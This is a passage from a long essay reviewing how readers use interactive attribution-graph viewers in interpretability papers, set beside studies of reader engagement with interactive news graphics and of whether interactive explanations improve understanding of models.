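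The most important thing missing from the authored figure may be a measure of how much it leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues can give the completeness of a pruned graph, but they deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour a simplified diagram accounts for. They reason that the diagrams omit necessary but boring parts on purpose, so a low score would not show that a diagram was bad. That is fair, but nobody can then say how much was lost between the graph in the viewer and the six-box diagram. They leave finding a better measure to future work.

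### How the viewer works

The viewer shows the pruned graph with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the possible outputs at the top. Each feature sits above the token on which it is active. In the Dallas graph, a node's height depends on the longest path that leads to it from the prompt, so edges always point upwards.

Hovering over a node shows information about it. Clicking selects the node, highlights it in pink and opens a panel that lists its strongest inputs and outputs side by side. Below these, the panel shows the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, then passages that activate it. The passages start with those that activate the feature most and continue with samples at lower levels, which helps readers notice when the strongest examples look tidier than the rest.

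In the graph for the acronym "DAG", for example, one feature helps the model say "DA". One of the feature's passages mentions the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The panel in Ameisen and colleagues lists 35 inputs to this feature. The two strongest come from features for "Digital" and "Analytics", as the diagram suggests. The third strongest is an error node, which the diagram omits. A few inputs are negative, including one from a feature for saying a short acronym.

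To trace a path, the reader clicks on one of the inputs, looks at what feeds that feature, and repeats this to work back towards the prompt. Clicking a node while holding Ctrl or Cmd pins it to a smaller graph in a separate panel. In that graph, clicking nodes while holding "g" merges them into a group. A reader who disagrees with a published group can therefore build another with the same operation the researchers used.

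Suppose a reader of the Dallas example wants to confirm the arrow from "capital" to "say a capital". This takes at least six steps:

1. Open the detailed graph from the link beside the diagram.
2. Find the two groups.
3. Select a feature in the "say a capital" group.
4. Read its passages and the tokens it promotes, and decide whether the label fits.
5. Look through its inputs for a feature from the "capital" group, and check that the connection is positive.
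6. Select that feature and read its passages as well.

These steps confirm one connection between two features. Lindsey and colleagues describe three features in the "say a capital" group and at least six in the "capital" group, so the arrow could stand for eighteen or more connections. Checking them all means reading at least nine sets of passages and three lists of inputs. Readers who accept the groups can save time, because the viewer adds up the connections between groups, but they are then relying on the grouping, which is the researchers' most subjective decision.

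Tracing gets much faster with practice. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can pick out a graph's key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. By contrast, an outside researcher describes spending several days annotating the features of a Dallas graph by hand in the LessWrong post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*.

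The public viewer is also a reduced version of the researchers' own. Ameisen and colleagues say they removed several analysis tools to make a simpler interface for inspecting graphs that already have labels. This is reasonable for a published page, but it makes the viewer better for following the researchers' account than for finding a different one.

Some parts of the computation are missing from both the diagram and the viewer. The graph includes only active features, so it can't show that a feature stayed inactive because something suppressed it. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, which can leave out the very step an example is meant to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after "(B)" in the list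 of options. Neither the graph nor the viewer could show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The Dallas example is less affected by this problem, and Neuronpedia now has a version of the Dallas graph that includes attention.

### What the graph lacks without the figure

Someone who opened the Dallas graph without the paper would see hundreds of nodes and couldn't tell which ones mattered. The figure adds a claim, that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and an order for reading the evidence. The researchers placed the boxes for convenience, so a box's position may not correspond to a token or a layer. Readers can follow the arrows upwards from the prompt without knowing what a layer is.

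The figures also show the intervention results, which are not in the graph. In the first set of experiments, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to minus twice its original activity. They redrew the diagram for each experiment, with a percentage beside every box showing how active that group remained and a list of the model's most likely answers.

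Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups to 0%, while "say a capital" stayed at 88%. The most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so the model still favored state capitals but had lost the information about which state. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model stopped giving capitals. The arrows in the original diagram don't show that some groups mattered less than others. In one of the five experiments, "Austin" remained at 91%.

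In the second set, the researchers repeated the California swap with features for four other places, each taken from a similar prompt.

| Features activated in place of Texas | City in the prompt they came from | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | Beijing (66%) |
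| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | Constantinople (93%) |

For the last three, the researchers had to activate the new features four times as strongly as for California and Georgia. They suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into a circuit that was processing a question about a state. The model's answer of "Constantinople" to a question about Dallas is still striking.

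The percentages beside the boxes deserve more caution than the answers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their method almost guarantees some of the effects. If the graph has a direct connection from one feature to another, suppressing the first will nearly always weaken the second, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections as the graph. The informative results are further along, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. The researchers also chose the strength of each intervention by trial and error. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, perhaps because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

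For open models, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* later announced a version of its own graph page that lets readers suppress nodes and groups themselves.

### How the two forms overlap

The simplified diagrams are partly interactive. Readers who hover over a box see the features inside it and the passages that activate them, so they can learn, without opening the viewer, that a "say Austin" feature responds to landmarks in central Texas. This is enough to judge whether a label is reasonable and whether the features in a box belong together. Readers still need the full graph to see the strengths of the connections and the features that the researchers left out of the boxes.

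Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and add that the graphs in the viewer are simplifications too. They warn that the short labels on features are very rough and that there is almost always more to a mechanism than they describe. The examples are also a selection, since the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

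They consider the viewer essential for their own research. They found the raw data of the graphs "not particularly useful on its own", and they count the interface among their most important contributions. They consider it optional for readers, because the simplified figures contain all the key results, but recommend it to people who want a richer sense of what happens in the model.

This advice is sensible for most readers, but Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure whether their groups of features are coherent, and left readers to check that themselves. Readers who use only the diagrams can do some of this checking by hovering over the boxes, but they have to trust the arrows and the decision about which features to leave out.

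## Do readers explore interactive graphics or skim past them?

Readers who never open a circuit paper's viewer see only what the authors put in the diagrams, so the viewer's value depends partly on how many people open it and what they do there. Much of the evidence comes from news sites and web tutorials, whose editors and designers have argued for a decade about whether readers use interactive graphics at all.

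### The New York Times and the 85% figure

In 2016 Archie Tse, deputy graphics editor of the New York Times, gave a talk called "Why We Are Doing Fewer Interactives". The newspaper used to make more graphics with steps, tabs and sliders, but Tse said that readers weren't getting to all the content. "Readers just want to scroll," he said. The Mario Blog's *Interactive graphics* (2016) quotes his three rules. The first is that if readers have to do anything except scroll, something spectacular has to happen. The second is that designers should assume nobody will see information that appears only when readers point at something. The third is that designers should remember, before making a graphic interactive, that getting it to work on every platform is expensive.

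The Times still made interactive graphics, but Tse said the bar for them was now very high. His team wrote and edited much more text than before, and made fewer small graphics for articles and more stand-alone visual stories. Martin Stabe, the editor in charge of interactive storytelling at the Financial Times, wrote that he spent much of his time keeping interactive elements to a minimum.

Circuit papers often break Tse's second rule. In the Dallas diagram, for example, readers have to hover over a box to see the features inside it. If Tse was right, the researchers should assume that readers will accept the labels without checking the features.

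Gregor Aisch, another graphics editor at the Times, found that about 85% of readers did not click on a prominent button in a couple of graphics the newspaper published in 2015. This figure is often quoted alongside Tse's rules. Aisch mentioned it in a conference talk, and the designer Dominikus Baur repeated it in his own talk and then on Medium.

The claim became broader as it spread. FlowingData, a blog about data visualization, reported that only 10 to 15% of readers who visit an interactive visualization on the Times site click on anything, which covers much more than one button. Meg Miller then covered Baur's talk for the design site Co.Design, in an article that Brandknew reposted as *The Problem With Interactive Graphics*. She wrote that readers interact with only 10 to 15% of the graphics and that 85% of visitors "simply ignore interactive infographics altogether".

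Aisch (2017), in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, corrected the claim that 85% of readers had ignored an interactive graphic. He wrote that they just hadn't clicked the button, so the 85% would include someone who studied the chart for five minutes without clicking. He accepted that most readers don't click, and concluded that important content should not depend on a click. But he thought the other 15% were worth serving, partly because interaction makes journalists' work more transparent. FlowingData's *Interactive visualization is still alive* repeated the correction and added, from experience running the site, that most visitors don't care enough to click on things.

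The original claim persisted after the correction. Conlen (2021) writes in *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* that it became a rule of thumb, and that many designers avoid interactivity because of it. He worries that an anecdote is leading them to choose worse ways to tell their stories. Conlen created Idyll, a language for writing interactive articles, so he is not neutral, but he also helped collect much better data.

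There is some evidence against Tse's explanation too. McKenna, Riche and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Narrative Flow*, compared ways of moving through a visual story in a study with 240 online participants. The visuals and the feedback readers got while navigating, such as animated transitions, affected how engaged they were. Moving continuously, as in scrolling, rather than in separate steps may have made no difference. But study participants will probably keep clicking for longer than newspaper readers, who can leave at any moment, so Tse could still be right about his own audience.

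### Why there are so few measurements

News publishers know a lot about what their readers click on, but Conlen notes that the large ones are generally unwilling to share their data. Academic researchers could collect such data themselves, but they rarely record what readers do. *User Engagement in Visualization* (Solen, Barth et al., 2026) reviewed 243 research articles that make claims about how visualizations engage people. Of the 197 that offered some evidence, only 12% used objective measures such as clicks, time spent or eye tracking, while 92% used subjective ones such as interviews and questionnaires.

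The review lists many findings that people like interactive visualizations, but some of the evidence was very thin, such as one participant calling a tool "fun and engaging" in an interview about something else. A participant's opinion of a tool also doesn't show how many people would have used it without being asked.

Usage data can show that readers skipped something, but it is weaker evidence that the readers who used it were paying attention. Solen and colleagues give the example of a museum visitor who clicks rapidly through an exhibit and may be thinking less about it than one who stops to read.

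### Three articles and their readers

The most detailed public data come from *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web* (Conlen, Kale and Heer, 2019). The study covered three interactive articles published online and promoted on social media. Software recorded how far each reader scrolled, how long they stayed and every change they made to the interactive parts. Nobody paid the readers or told them to explore. The researchers reported data from over 50,000 sessions, and the separate counts in Conlen's dissertation add up to about 72,000.

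| | *Beat Basics* | *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | *How To: Tune a Guitar* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 7,055 | 55,193 |
| Median time on a computer | 86 seconds | 116 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Median time on a mobile device | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Reached the end, on a computer | 73% | 76% | 45% |

The medians are more useful than the averages because some people leave a page open while they do something else. The average time on a computer for *Beat Basics* was almost 54 minutes.

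Many people scrolled quickly to the end of the article and left, so reaching the end did not always mean reading it. Others scrolled down for a preview, then went back to the top and read more slowly. When the researchers looked for distinct types of reader, they mostly found a continuum, from people who used none of the interactive elements to people who tried all of them several times.

*Beat Basics*, by a computer science undergraduate, explains the difference between the musical rhythms 3/4 and 6/8. Its main graphics are two wheels that play the rhythms when the reader points at them. On computers, 85% of readers played a rhythm, and the median number of interactions was 16. Three quarters used at least one of the wheels, and 54% used links in the text that also played the rhythms. The student had instructed readers to compare the rhythms, and the median reader switched between them six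 times, which suggests that most followed the instructions.

This happens to be the same percentage as in the story about the Times, but here it is the share of readers who did interact. The wheels were the point of the article, since reading about a rhythm is a poor substitute for hearing it. Readers also only had to hover over a wheel to start it, and some probably did so by accident while moving the cursor across the page.

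Accidental pointing can greatly inflate usage figures. *Competing Models* (2020) uses recordings of people exploring the Wall Street Journal graphic "Inside America's Boardroom". The average session contained 391 hovers. When the researchers kept only hovers longer than a second, and only sessions with enough of them, the average fell to 27. The 85% figure for *Beat Basics* may therefore be somewhat high, although sixteen interactions are hard to explain as accidents.

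The guitar article gave readers a virtual guitar with strings to pluck and pegs to turn. The median reader on a computer plucked a string 22 times and made 42 tuning adjustments, and 23% tuned all six strings. Fewer people used the less central parts. 14% clicked a button to hear an example of beat frequencies, the pulsing sound of two notes that are nearly in tune, and 2% adjusted the example.

The guitar's popularity didn't last through the article. The article included several prompts to tune it, but the median reader had one tuning session. Conlen suggests that the later material was too advanced for some people, or that the novelty had worn off. Readers of a circuit paper with a separate graph for each example could likewise open the first graph and skip the rest.

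### The article closest to machine-learning publishing

Two PhD students in computer science wrote *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* for a workshop on visual explanations of AI, and data scientists shared it on Reddit. Dimensionality reduction simplifies data that has many measurements per item, often into a flat map with similar items close together. The article applies it to artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It first sorts them by brightness, then arranges them in two dimensions with a slider for readers to adjust, and finally introduces three algorithms that data scientists use. Clicking a button shows an algorithm's details and redraws the map with it.

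Out of every 100 readers on a computer, about 76 reached the end of the article, and about 45 (59% of those who reached the end) clicked to select another algorithm. Only about 15 then used the redrawn map. The rest of those who clicked may have looked at the map or read the details, but they did not point at individual artworks to see what had changed.

The 41% who reached the end without clicking missed part of the explanation. They could still understand the main idea, but Conlen thought they would need the details to apply the algorithms properly.

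The slider did worse, with a median of zero interactions. People who moved it tended to drag it all the way to the other end. One author had said beforehand that if readers mostly used two positions, perhaps the slider should have been a button. The obvious way to find out what the slider does is to go back and forth between it and the artworks, but only about 5% of readers did this.

Following a path from node to node through an attribution graph is much more like this last activity than like clicking a button. Even a trained reader can need almost ten minutes for one graph, whereas three quarters of the readers on computers had left the dimensionality-reduction article within six and a half minutes, including the time they spent on the text.

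People on mobile devices saw less of the article. About 48% reached the end, and 38% of those clicked for details of the other algorithms, or 18% of all mobile readers. This is partly because all three articles were designed mainly for computers, with many features switched off or simplified on smaller screens. Across the three, the median mobile visit lasted between a quarter and half as long as the median visit on a computer.

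Some phone users were interested in interaction. The guitar article worked best on phones, and 34% of its mobile readers tried to tune the guitar, though only 6% tuned all six strings. Most had first dismissed a warning about the download size. A viewer with hundreds of nodes and keyboard shortcuts is harder to adapt to a phone than an interactive guitar.

Conlen and colleagues concluded that readers are willing to interact, but mostly with elements central to the story. This fits their data well, but they did not test it directly, because no article had one version where a widget was central and another where the same widget was optional. Two of the three articles were also about music, and many of the readers came from Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum where people might be unusually willing to try things out.

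### Does an introduction lead readers to explore?

Circuit papers usually explain an example before inviting readers to look at the full graph. One hope for this martini glass structure is that a good introduction will show readers what to look for and make them want to find more.

*Storytelling in Information Visualizations* (Boy, Détienne and Fekete, 2015) reports three online field experiments on whether readers explore interactive graphics. The researchers ran them on a popular news and opinion site and on a gallery of visualizations, to observe people who had come to read or browse. Some visitors got a short story that introduced the data before they could explore it, while others got the same visualization without the story. The researchers counted clicks and hovers, measured how long people stayed, and translated the recorded events into a common set of actions.

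The introductory story was expected to encourage people to explore the data, but it did not seem to. People who had seen it were no more engaged in exploring than people who hadn't.

Readers may have learned the interesting part from the stories and seen no reason to look for more. Or people who like exploring data may do so with or without an introduction. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and a null result can also hide a small effect. But the results make it risky for a researcher to assume that a clear walkthrough of the Dallas example will lead readers to explore the graph.

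Many readers may just prefer text. Greussing and Boomgaarden (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls*, cite earlier studies in which people reading news online concentrated on the text and used graphics mainly to help them understand it. (Their own experiment was about learning, and whether interaction improves understanding is a separate question.)

### What people do with thousands of data points

The articles and news graphics above are small compared with an attribution graph. In *Expectation Versus Reality*, Ha, Kern and colleagues (2020) studied graphics closer to that size, a map of 2,915 restaurants in Toronto and another of 1,951 crimes in St. Louis. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs, to explore the maps, and paid them a dollar for taking part plus 50 cents for each insight they wrote down. The researchers wanted to test a system that guessed which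 points a person was interested in and brought those to the front.

The system learned from clicks, but participants rarely clicked. In the first experiment, the 200 participants clicked an average of nine points on the Toronto map and seven on the St. Louis map. They hovered much more often, and had little reason to click because hovering over a restaurant or crime already showed nearly the same information.

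Ha and colleagues then repeated the study with 200 participants and removed the information that appeared on hovering, so people had to click to learn anything about a point. The averages rose to 40 and 23, still little more than 1% of each map, and a few enthusiasts pulled the averages up. More than half of the participants (110) clicked on fewer than five points.

More than nine in ten of the insights in both experiments were shallow, even though the instructions for the second said that obvious insights would not earn the bonus. A typical one was "A majority of the crimes committed are theft-related", which a person can see at a glance from the colours on the map. The researchers were hoping for more insights like one from a participant who worked out where Toronto's Chinatown must be and named the streets around it.

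These participants are a poor model for someone who has chosen to read a paper about language models. The researchers acknowledge that some were probably clicking through to get paid, and people in the earlier in-person trials had given better answers. But the participants spent almost half an hour on the two maps and rated the system as easy to use. They seem to have struggled because the amount of data overwhelmed them and they had no specific question to answer. A reader who opens a circuit viewer out of curiosity also faces a lot of data without a specific question, and the data describe unfamiliar features instead of restaurants.

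### How many of 10,000 readers would open a viewer?

The rates cited so far vary so much that a designer could use them to defend almost any decision. The table applies them to an imaginary circuit paper with 10,000 readers and an optional viewer. It also includes Distill's notebooks, which about 3% of viewers of the relevant articles had opened by August 2018. The rates for *Beat Basics* and the guitar article are for readers on computers.

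| If readers opened the viewer as often as people… | Rate | Readers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| adjusted the beat frequencies in the guitar article | 2% | 200 |
| opened a notebook from a Distill article | 3% | 300 |
| played the beat-frequency example | 14% | 1,400 |
| clicked a prominent button in Times graphics | 15% | 1,500 |
| clicked for details of an algorithm, on a mobile device | 18% | 1,800 |
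| clicked for details of an algorithm, on a computer | 45% | 4,500 |
| played a rhythm in *Beat Basics* | 85% | 8,500 |

The largest differences probably come from how much the article depends on its interactive part. Readers who don't play the rhythms in *Beat Basics* miss its subject, but readers can still learn to tune a guitar without using the beat-frequency controls. Effort also matters. *Beat Basics* readers only had to move the pointer, but Distill readers had to leave the article for a page of code.

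The device people read on also affects how many open an interactive graphic. About 45% of the dimensionality-reduction article's sessions were on computers. If the imaginary paper had the same mix of devices and the same click rates, about 2,000 people on computers and 1,000 on mobile devices would open the viewer. That total of 3,000 is a third lower than it would be if everyone clicked at the computer rate.

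A circuit viewer is optional, takes time to learn and works best on a large screen, so the first four rows of the table are a better guide than the higher rates for the algorithm buttons and *Beat Basics*. It seems reasonable to guess that 200 to 1,500 of the 10,000 readers would open it. In the dimensionality-reduction article, about a third of the people who clicked for details went on to use the graphic. At that rate, roughly 70 to 500 readers would inspect any nodes.

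This estimate is rough and based on other people's audiences, but it suggests that over 90% of a team's readers may never look at the full graph, even if the viewer is well made.

### How specialists may differ

A researcher who wants to build on a circuit finding, or suspects it's wrong, has a much stronger reason to open the graph than a casual visitor does. Specialists are also more likely to read at a desk and to have used a similar viewer. Some studies that Solen and colleagues reviewed found that interest in the subject, education and knowing how to use a tool affect engagement with visualizations.

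Of the three articles in Conlen and colleagues' data, the one on dimensionality reduction had the most technical subject. Its readers stayed longest, paused more often and usually read the sections in order, but most of them still didn't use the slider. The article was written for beginners, however, and an expert would have had little to learn from the slider.

Mayer, Donnay and colleagues (2024), in *Expert exploranation for communicating scientific methods*, studied "exploranation", which combines explanation with free exploration and is usually used to bring science to the public. Drawing on a case study in conflict research, they argue that it also helps researchers communicate directly with each other. This supports giving experts something to explore, but it does not show how many would explore it unprompted.

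Interpretability publishers have released a few counts of their own. Only 3% of Distill readers opened a notebook, which is sobering because many people who read a machine-learning journal can program, though running code is a bigger step than clicking on a graph. Visitors to Neuronpedia generated at least 7,000 graphs, which shows interest in the tool, but a few enthusiasts could have made a large share of them. The count also leaves out people who only looked at graphs others had made, so it can't be turned into a rate like those in the table.

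A count of visits to the Dallas graph would not distinguish a reader who traced the route from Dallas to Austin from one who saw hundreds of nodes and closed the page. A more useful log would record which nodes readers selected, whether they stayed long enough to read the passages, and whether they followed a connection from one feature to the next. The software that recorded the guitar readers could already distinguish brushing a string from tuning all six.

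## Do readers understand more when they can interact?

A reader could click on twenty nodes in the Dallas graph without noticing that the model also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, while another reader could learn this from one sentence of the text. Researchers can't tell from reader logs which of them understood the finding, so they have to ask people questions.

Researchers measure several outcomes, and the results often conflict. Objective comprehension is how well people answer questions about how something works, such as what a model would do if its input changed. Task accuracy is how well they do a task with an explanation, such as deciding whether to accept the model's answer. Many researchers also record how long people take and how well they feel they have understood.

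### Why interaction might help

In *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (2020) make the broadest case for interactive articles. They reviewed research on education, journalism and visualization alongside more than sixty interactive articles, and argued that these articles help readers learn and keep them more engaged than static ones do. They think interactive articles can do this in five ways: by connecting people with data, making systems playful, prompting readers to reflect, personalising the text and reducing how much readers have to hold in mind at once.

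Some of these proposals are based on research about learning in general. Students learn more when they explain material to themselves, and remember more when they have to recall it for a quiz. People also learn better when information is presented in segments. An interactive article can ask readers to draw their guess before it shows them a chart, or hide the details of a diagram until they select a part. Readers can also run a simulation in the article without installing anything.

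A circuit viewer mostly uses only one of these techniques, showing details on demand. Readers seldom have to explain or recall anything, although the HeadVis paper comes close when it suggests guessing what an attention head attends to. Some of the other techniques don't need a computer. An author could print a quiz question in a PDF, so evidence that quizzes work doesn't show that interactive articles do.

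Hohman and his co-authors admit that few people have tested whether interactive articles improve learning, and that laboratory results may not apply to ordinary reading. They also warn that interaction can distract. Hohman was more confident in an interview with the website Storybench, where he said the techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". Like Conlen, he makes interactive articles himself, so experiments by people with less invested in the format are a useful check.

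### Learning how an algorithm works

Some of the best evidence for interaction comes from an experiment on university admissions. For *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) invented 100 student profiles and trained a simple model to sort applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. They randomly assigned people on Mechanical Turk to one of five explanations of the model. The results cover 199 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms.

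One group saw only a list of the attributes the model considered. Two groups could browse a fixed set of profiles with the model's decisions. The remaining two could change an applicant's attributes, such as a test score, and watch the decision change. One static version and one interactive version also had a bar chart showing how much each attribute contributed to the decision.

Participants then took a twelve-question quiz. Some questions asked them to predict the model's decision about an applicant, and others asked which of two changes would help an applicant more. Participants could guess that better grades help, so the researchers also hid the names of three attributes and asked what would happen if their values went up. Participants could answer these questions only from what they had learned about the model.

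The averages below come from adding each group's reported difference to the average for the text-only group.

| Explanation | Correct answers out of 12 | Rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static profiles with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive profiles | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive profiles with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

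Interaction added between 1.5 and 1.8 correct answers. Cheng and colleagues report about two, but judging by their figures, they seem to have counted the text-only group in the static baseline. The bar chart added less, between 0.6 and 0.8. People with a bachelor's degree scored higher overall, but the researchers found no sign that education or technical literacy changed how much interaction helped.

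The interactive groups also spent over four minutes longer, which could explain some of their advantage. Compared with the text-only group, people with the static bar chart got 1.3 more answers right and spent 2.7 more minutes. People with the interactive bar chart got 2.9 more right and spent 7.1 more minutes, so they gained slightly fewer correct answers per extra minute. The paper also describes the time as spent using the explanations to answer the quiz. If participants could go back to the interactive version during the quiz, they could have used it to test some of the answers.

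A bigger problem for circuit papers is that these participants used a live model, and the published viewer doesn't run one. The result therefore supports tools like *circuit-tracer*, which run interventions on an open model, more than it supports the viewer. The bar chart is closer to an authored circuit figure because it shows how the parts of a calculation lead to an answer, and it helped even without interaction.

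A more recent experiment let people ask questions. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave static explanations of an image classifier to 60 people, randomly divided into three equal groups. One group discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose. Another talked to LLaVa-1.5, the general-purpose model EMCEE was built from, and the third read about the explanations on their own.

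The researchers tested everyone before and after. The EMCEE group improved more than either other group, both in understanding and in picking the best classifier using only the explanations. Both chatbots were interactive, so the difference between their results must come from their responses. An interactive viewer can't rephrase an explanation for a confused reader, and the experiment doesn't show that clicking on things would have helped.

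### Making decisions with an explanation

Understanding a model better should help people decide when to trust it. Liu, Lai and Tan tested this on a much larger scale in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), with 1,296 people in each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

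Each participant made twenty decisions. In the static version, participants saw the model's prediction, and colours marked the details that influenced it. The interactive version also let them edit the defendant's details or delete words from the biography to see whether the prediction changed. Some people had an explanation only during training, others had one throughout, and a control group had no help.

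Interaction did not make people's decisions reliably more accurate in any of the tasks. Explanations shown during the decisions helped in the task about professions, but static ones helped about as much as interactive ones. People with interactive explanations were no better at rejecting the model's wrong answers. They took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others, some of whom had no explanation.

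These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because the studies measured different outcomes. In the task about release before trial, the model was right about 68% of the time for the ages it had been trained on and only 55% of the time for younger defendants, so even someone who understood it perfectly would have understood a mediocre predictor. The experiment does show that an interactive explanation can take people several minutes to use without making them better at the task.

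Liu and colleagues had also watched 15 people use the tool in a pilot study. Some ignored the interactive controls unless prompted, and others played with them so much that the session ran over. One participant used them on the first few examples to find where the model's answer changed, then stopped because they were no longer needed. This is a sensible way to use an interactive explanation, but someone reading a log of clicks might mistake it for loss of interest.

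Specialists might get more out of interaction. The 18 participants in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), by Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, were mostly master's and PhD students in machine learning. They looked at photographs of birds and accepted or rejected a model's guess at each species. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right half the time.

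In the static version, participants saw five similar photographs from the training data, with the matching parts marked. In the interactive version, they could also choose which patches of the photograph the model should look at, and it would guess again. They did this about twice per photograph on average.

Over 1,400 decisions, participants were right 72.7% of the time with the static version and 73.6% with the interactive one. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between people. Both groups rejected wrong guesses only about 60% of the time.

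How much interaction helped seems to have depended on whether the model corrected its mistakes. When its first prediction was wrong and stayed the same after it was given other patches, participants made the right decision only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When the prediction changed to the correct species, they were right 65% of the time. Participants probably trusted the model more when it kept giving the same answer, even if that answer was wrong.

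Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the task left little room for improvement, because most of the birds were in the middle of the picture and the model was already focused on them. They also blame the model, which often stayed wrong wherever people directed its attention. The study had only 18 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it is a reason not to assume that interaction will help experts just because they know how to use it.

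### Reading a network of nodes and links

An attribution graph is harder to take in than a photograph, and readers can easily lose their place in it. In *Active Reading of Visualizations*, Walny, Huron and colleagues (2017) studied how people cope with this kind of diagram. They first gave six people printed diagrams of a small social network, pens, tape and transparent sheets. The participants traced links with their fingers, crossed out names they had dealt with and redrew parts of the network the way they preferred.

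The researchers then tested whether drawing on a diagram makes people more accurate. Sixteen students used a large touchscreen to answer questions about networks of 20, 40 and 80 nodes. In the basic version, touching a node highlighted its neighbours. The other version added a digital pen with three colours. Every student used both versions, and together they completed 768 trials.

One task was to find the highest number of links that any node had, then count the nodes with that many. The other was to count the nodes within two steps of a given node. The researchers measured each error as a percentage of the correct answer:

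error = 100 × |answer − correct| / correct.

If the correct answer was 20 and a student said 17, the error was 15%.

The pen helped most with the largest networks. With 80 nodes, it reduced the average error by about 12 percentage points in the first task and 5 in the second. The benefits for smaller networks were weaker or less certain. Drawing with the pen nearly doubled the time for the first task on the two larger sizes, but it made no clear difference to the time for the second task on the larger networks.

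This comparison shows that people make fewer mistakes when they can keep track of where they have been. Both versions were interactive, so it doesn't show that an interactive network is better than a printed one. The task of counting nodes within two steps resembles asking which features in an attribution graph could affect an answer through one intermediate step, and pruned graphs can easily have 80 nodes or more. The published viewer lets readers pin and group nodes, which should serve some of the same purpose as a pen.

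However, a person can count links correctly without knowing what any of them mean. The students correctly answered questions about the shape of a network, but a circuit reader also has to judge labels and work out what the connected features do together. Readers probably need to keep their place to do this well, but that alone won't be enough.

### When an author points out the answer

Authored figures also have experimental support. *Data Storytelling in Data Visualisation* (Shao, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary charts with "data stories", charts that an author has edited to convey a particular message. The researchers removed clutter, coloured the important data, added notes and wrote titles that stated the main finding. In half of the cases, they also changed the type of chart. They kept everything static to separate the effects of editing from those of interaction.

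The 103 participants each saw three ordinary charts and three data stories about subjects such as emissions and land use. They answered four multiple-choice questions about each. Some questions were about a value in the chart, such as the share of land used for grazing in 1900. Others were about what the data showed, such as which fuel's emissions had risen most between 1950 and 1980.

The researchers corrected each score for guessing with the formula

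corrected score = right − wrong / (*k* − 1),

where *k* is the number of options, then expressed it as a share of the questions. With four options, a person who guesses everything will average zero. The median corrected score was 0.67 for the ordinary charts and 0.89 for the data stories, which is what a participant would get with nine and eleven right answers out of twelve.

Data stories improved accuracy on both kinds of question, with the largest average gain on questions about a single message. They didn't save time overall. People answered the single-message questions about four seconds faster but took slightly longer to look up individual numbers, though the slowdown could be chance. The benefits didn't depend on how well people read charts, which is surprising because advocates often recommend data stories for people who struggle with charts.

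The comparison's design favored the data stories because Shao and colleagues matched the questions to the information the stories highlighted, and some titles must have come close to giving the answer. A fairer reading is that people understand an author's intended message more accurately when the author points it out.

The Dallas diagram should help readers remember the route through Texas in the same way. We can't tell from the experiment how well readers of an authored figure would answer questions about what it leaves out.

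### Feeling that you understand

Readers can misjudge how much an interactive page taught them, yet authors often evaluate such a page by whether readers say it helped. Cheng and colleagues' bar chart improved quiz scores but barely changed how well people thought they understood the model. The researchers suggest that people underestimated what they had learned because the chart made them aware of how complicated the model was.

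Liu and colleagues found that in both tasks about defendants, people were more likely to call the model's help useful when they could interact with it, even though it had not improved their decisions. Static charts can create a false impression too. 101 of the 102 people who answered Shao and colleagues' question said the storytelling elements helped them find information quickly, but they were no faster overall.

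The feeling of understanding also depends on the kind of interaction. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people twelve mock explanations of a bird classifier, in sessions of about an hour and a half. The participants varied in how much they knew about machine learning and birds. Each explanation was either static or had one of three interactive features:

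- **Filtering** used a slider to hide the less important parts of the explanation.
- **Overlays** named a part of the bird, or showed where it was, when the participant pointed at the explanation.
- **Counterfactuals** let the participant edit the bird, for instance by making a red wing blue, and see how the explanation and the model's guess changed.

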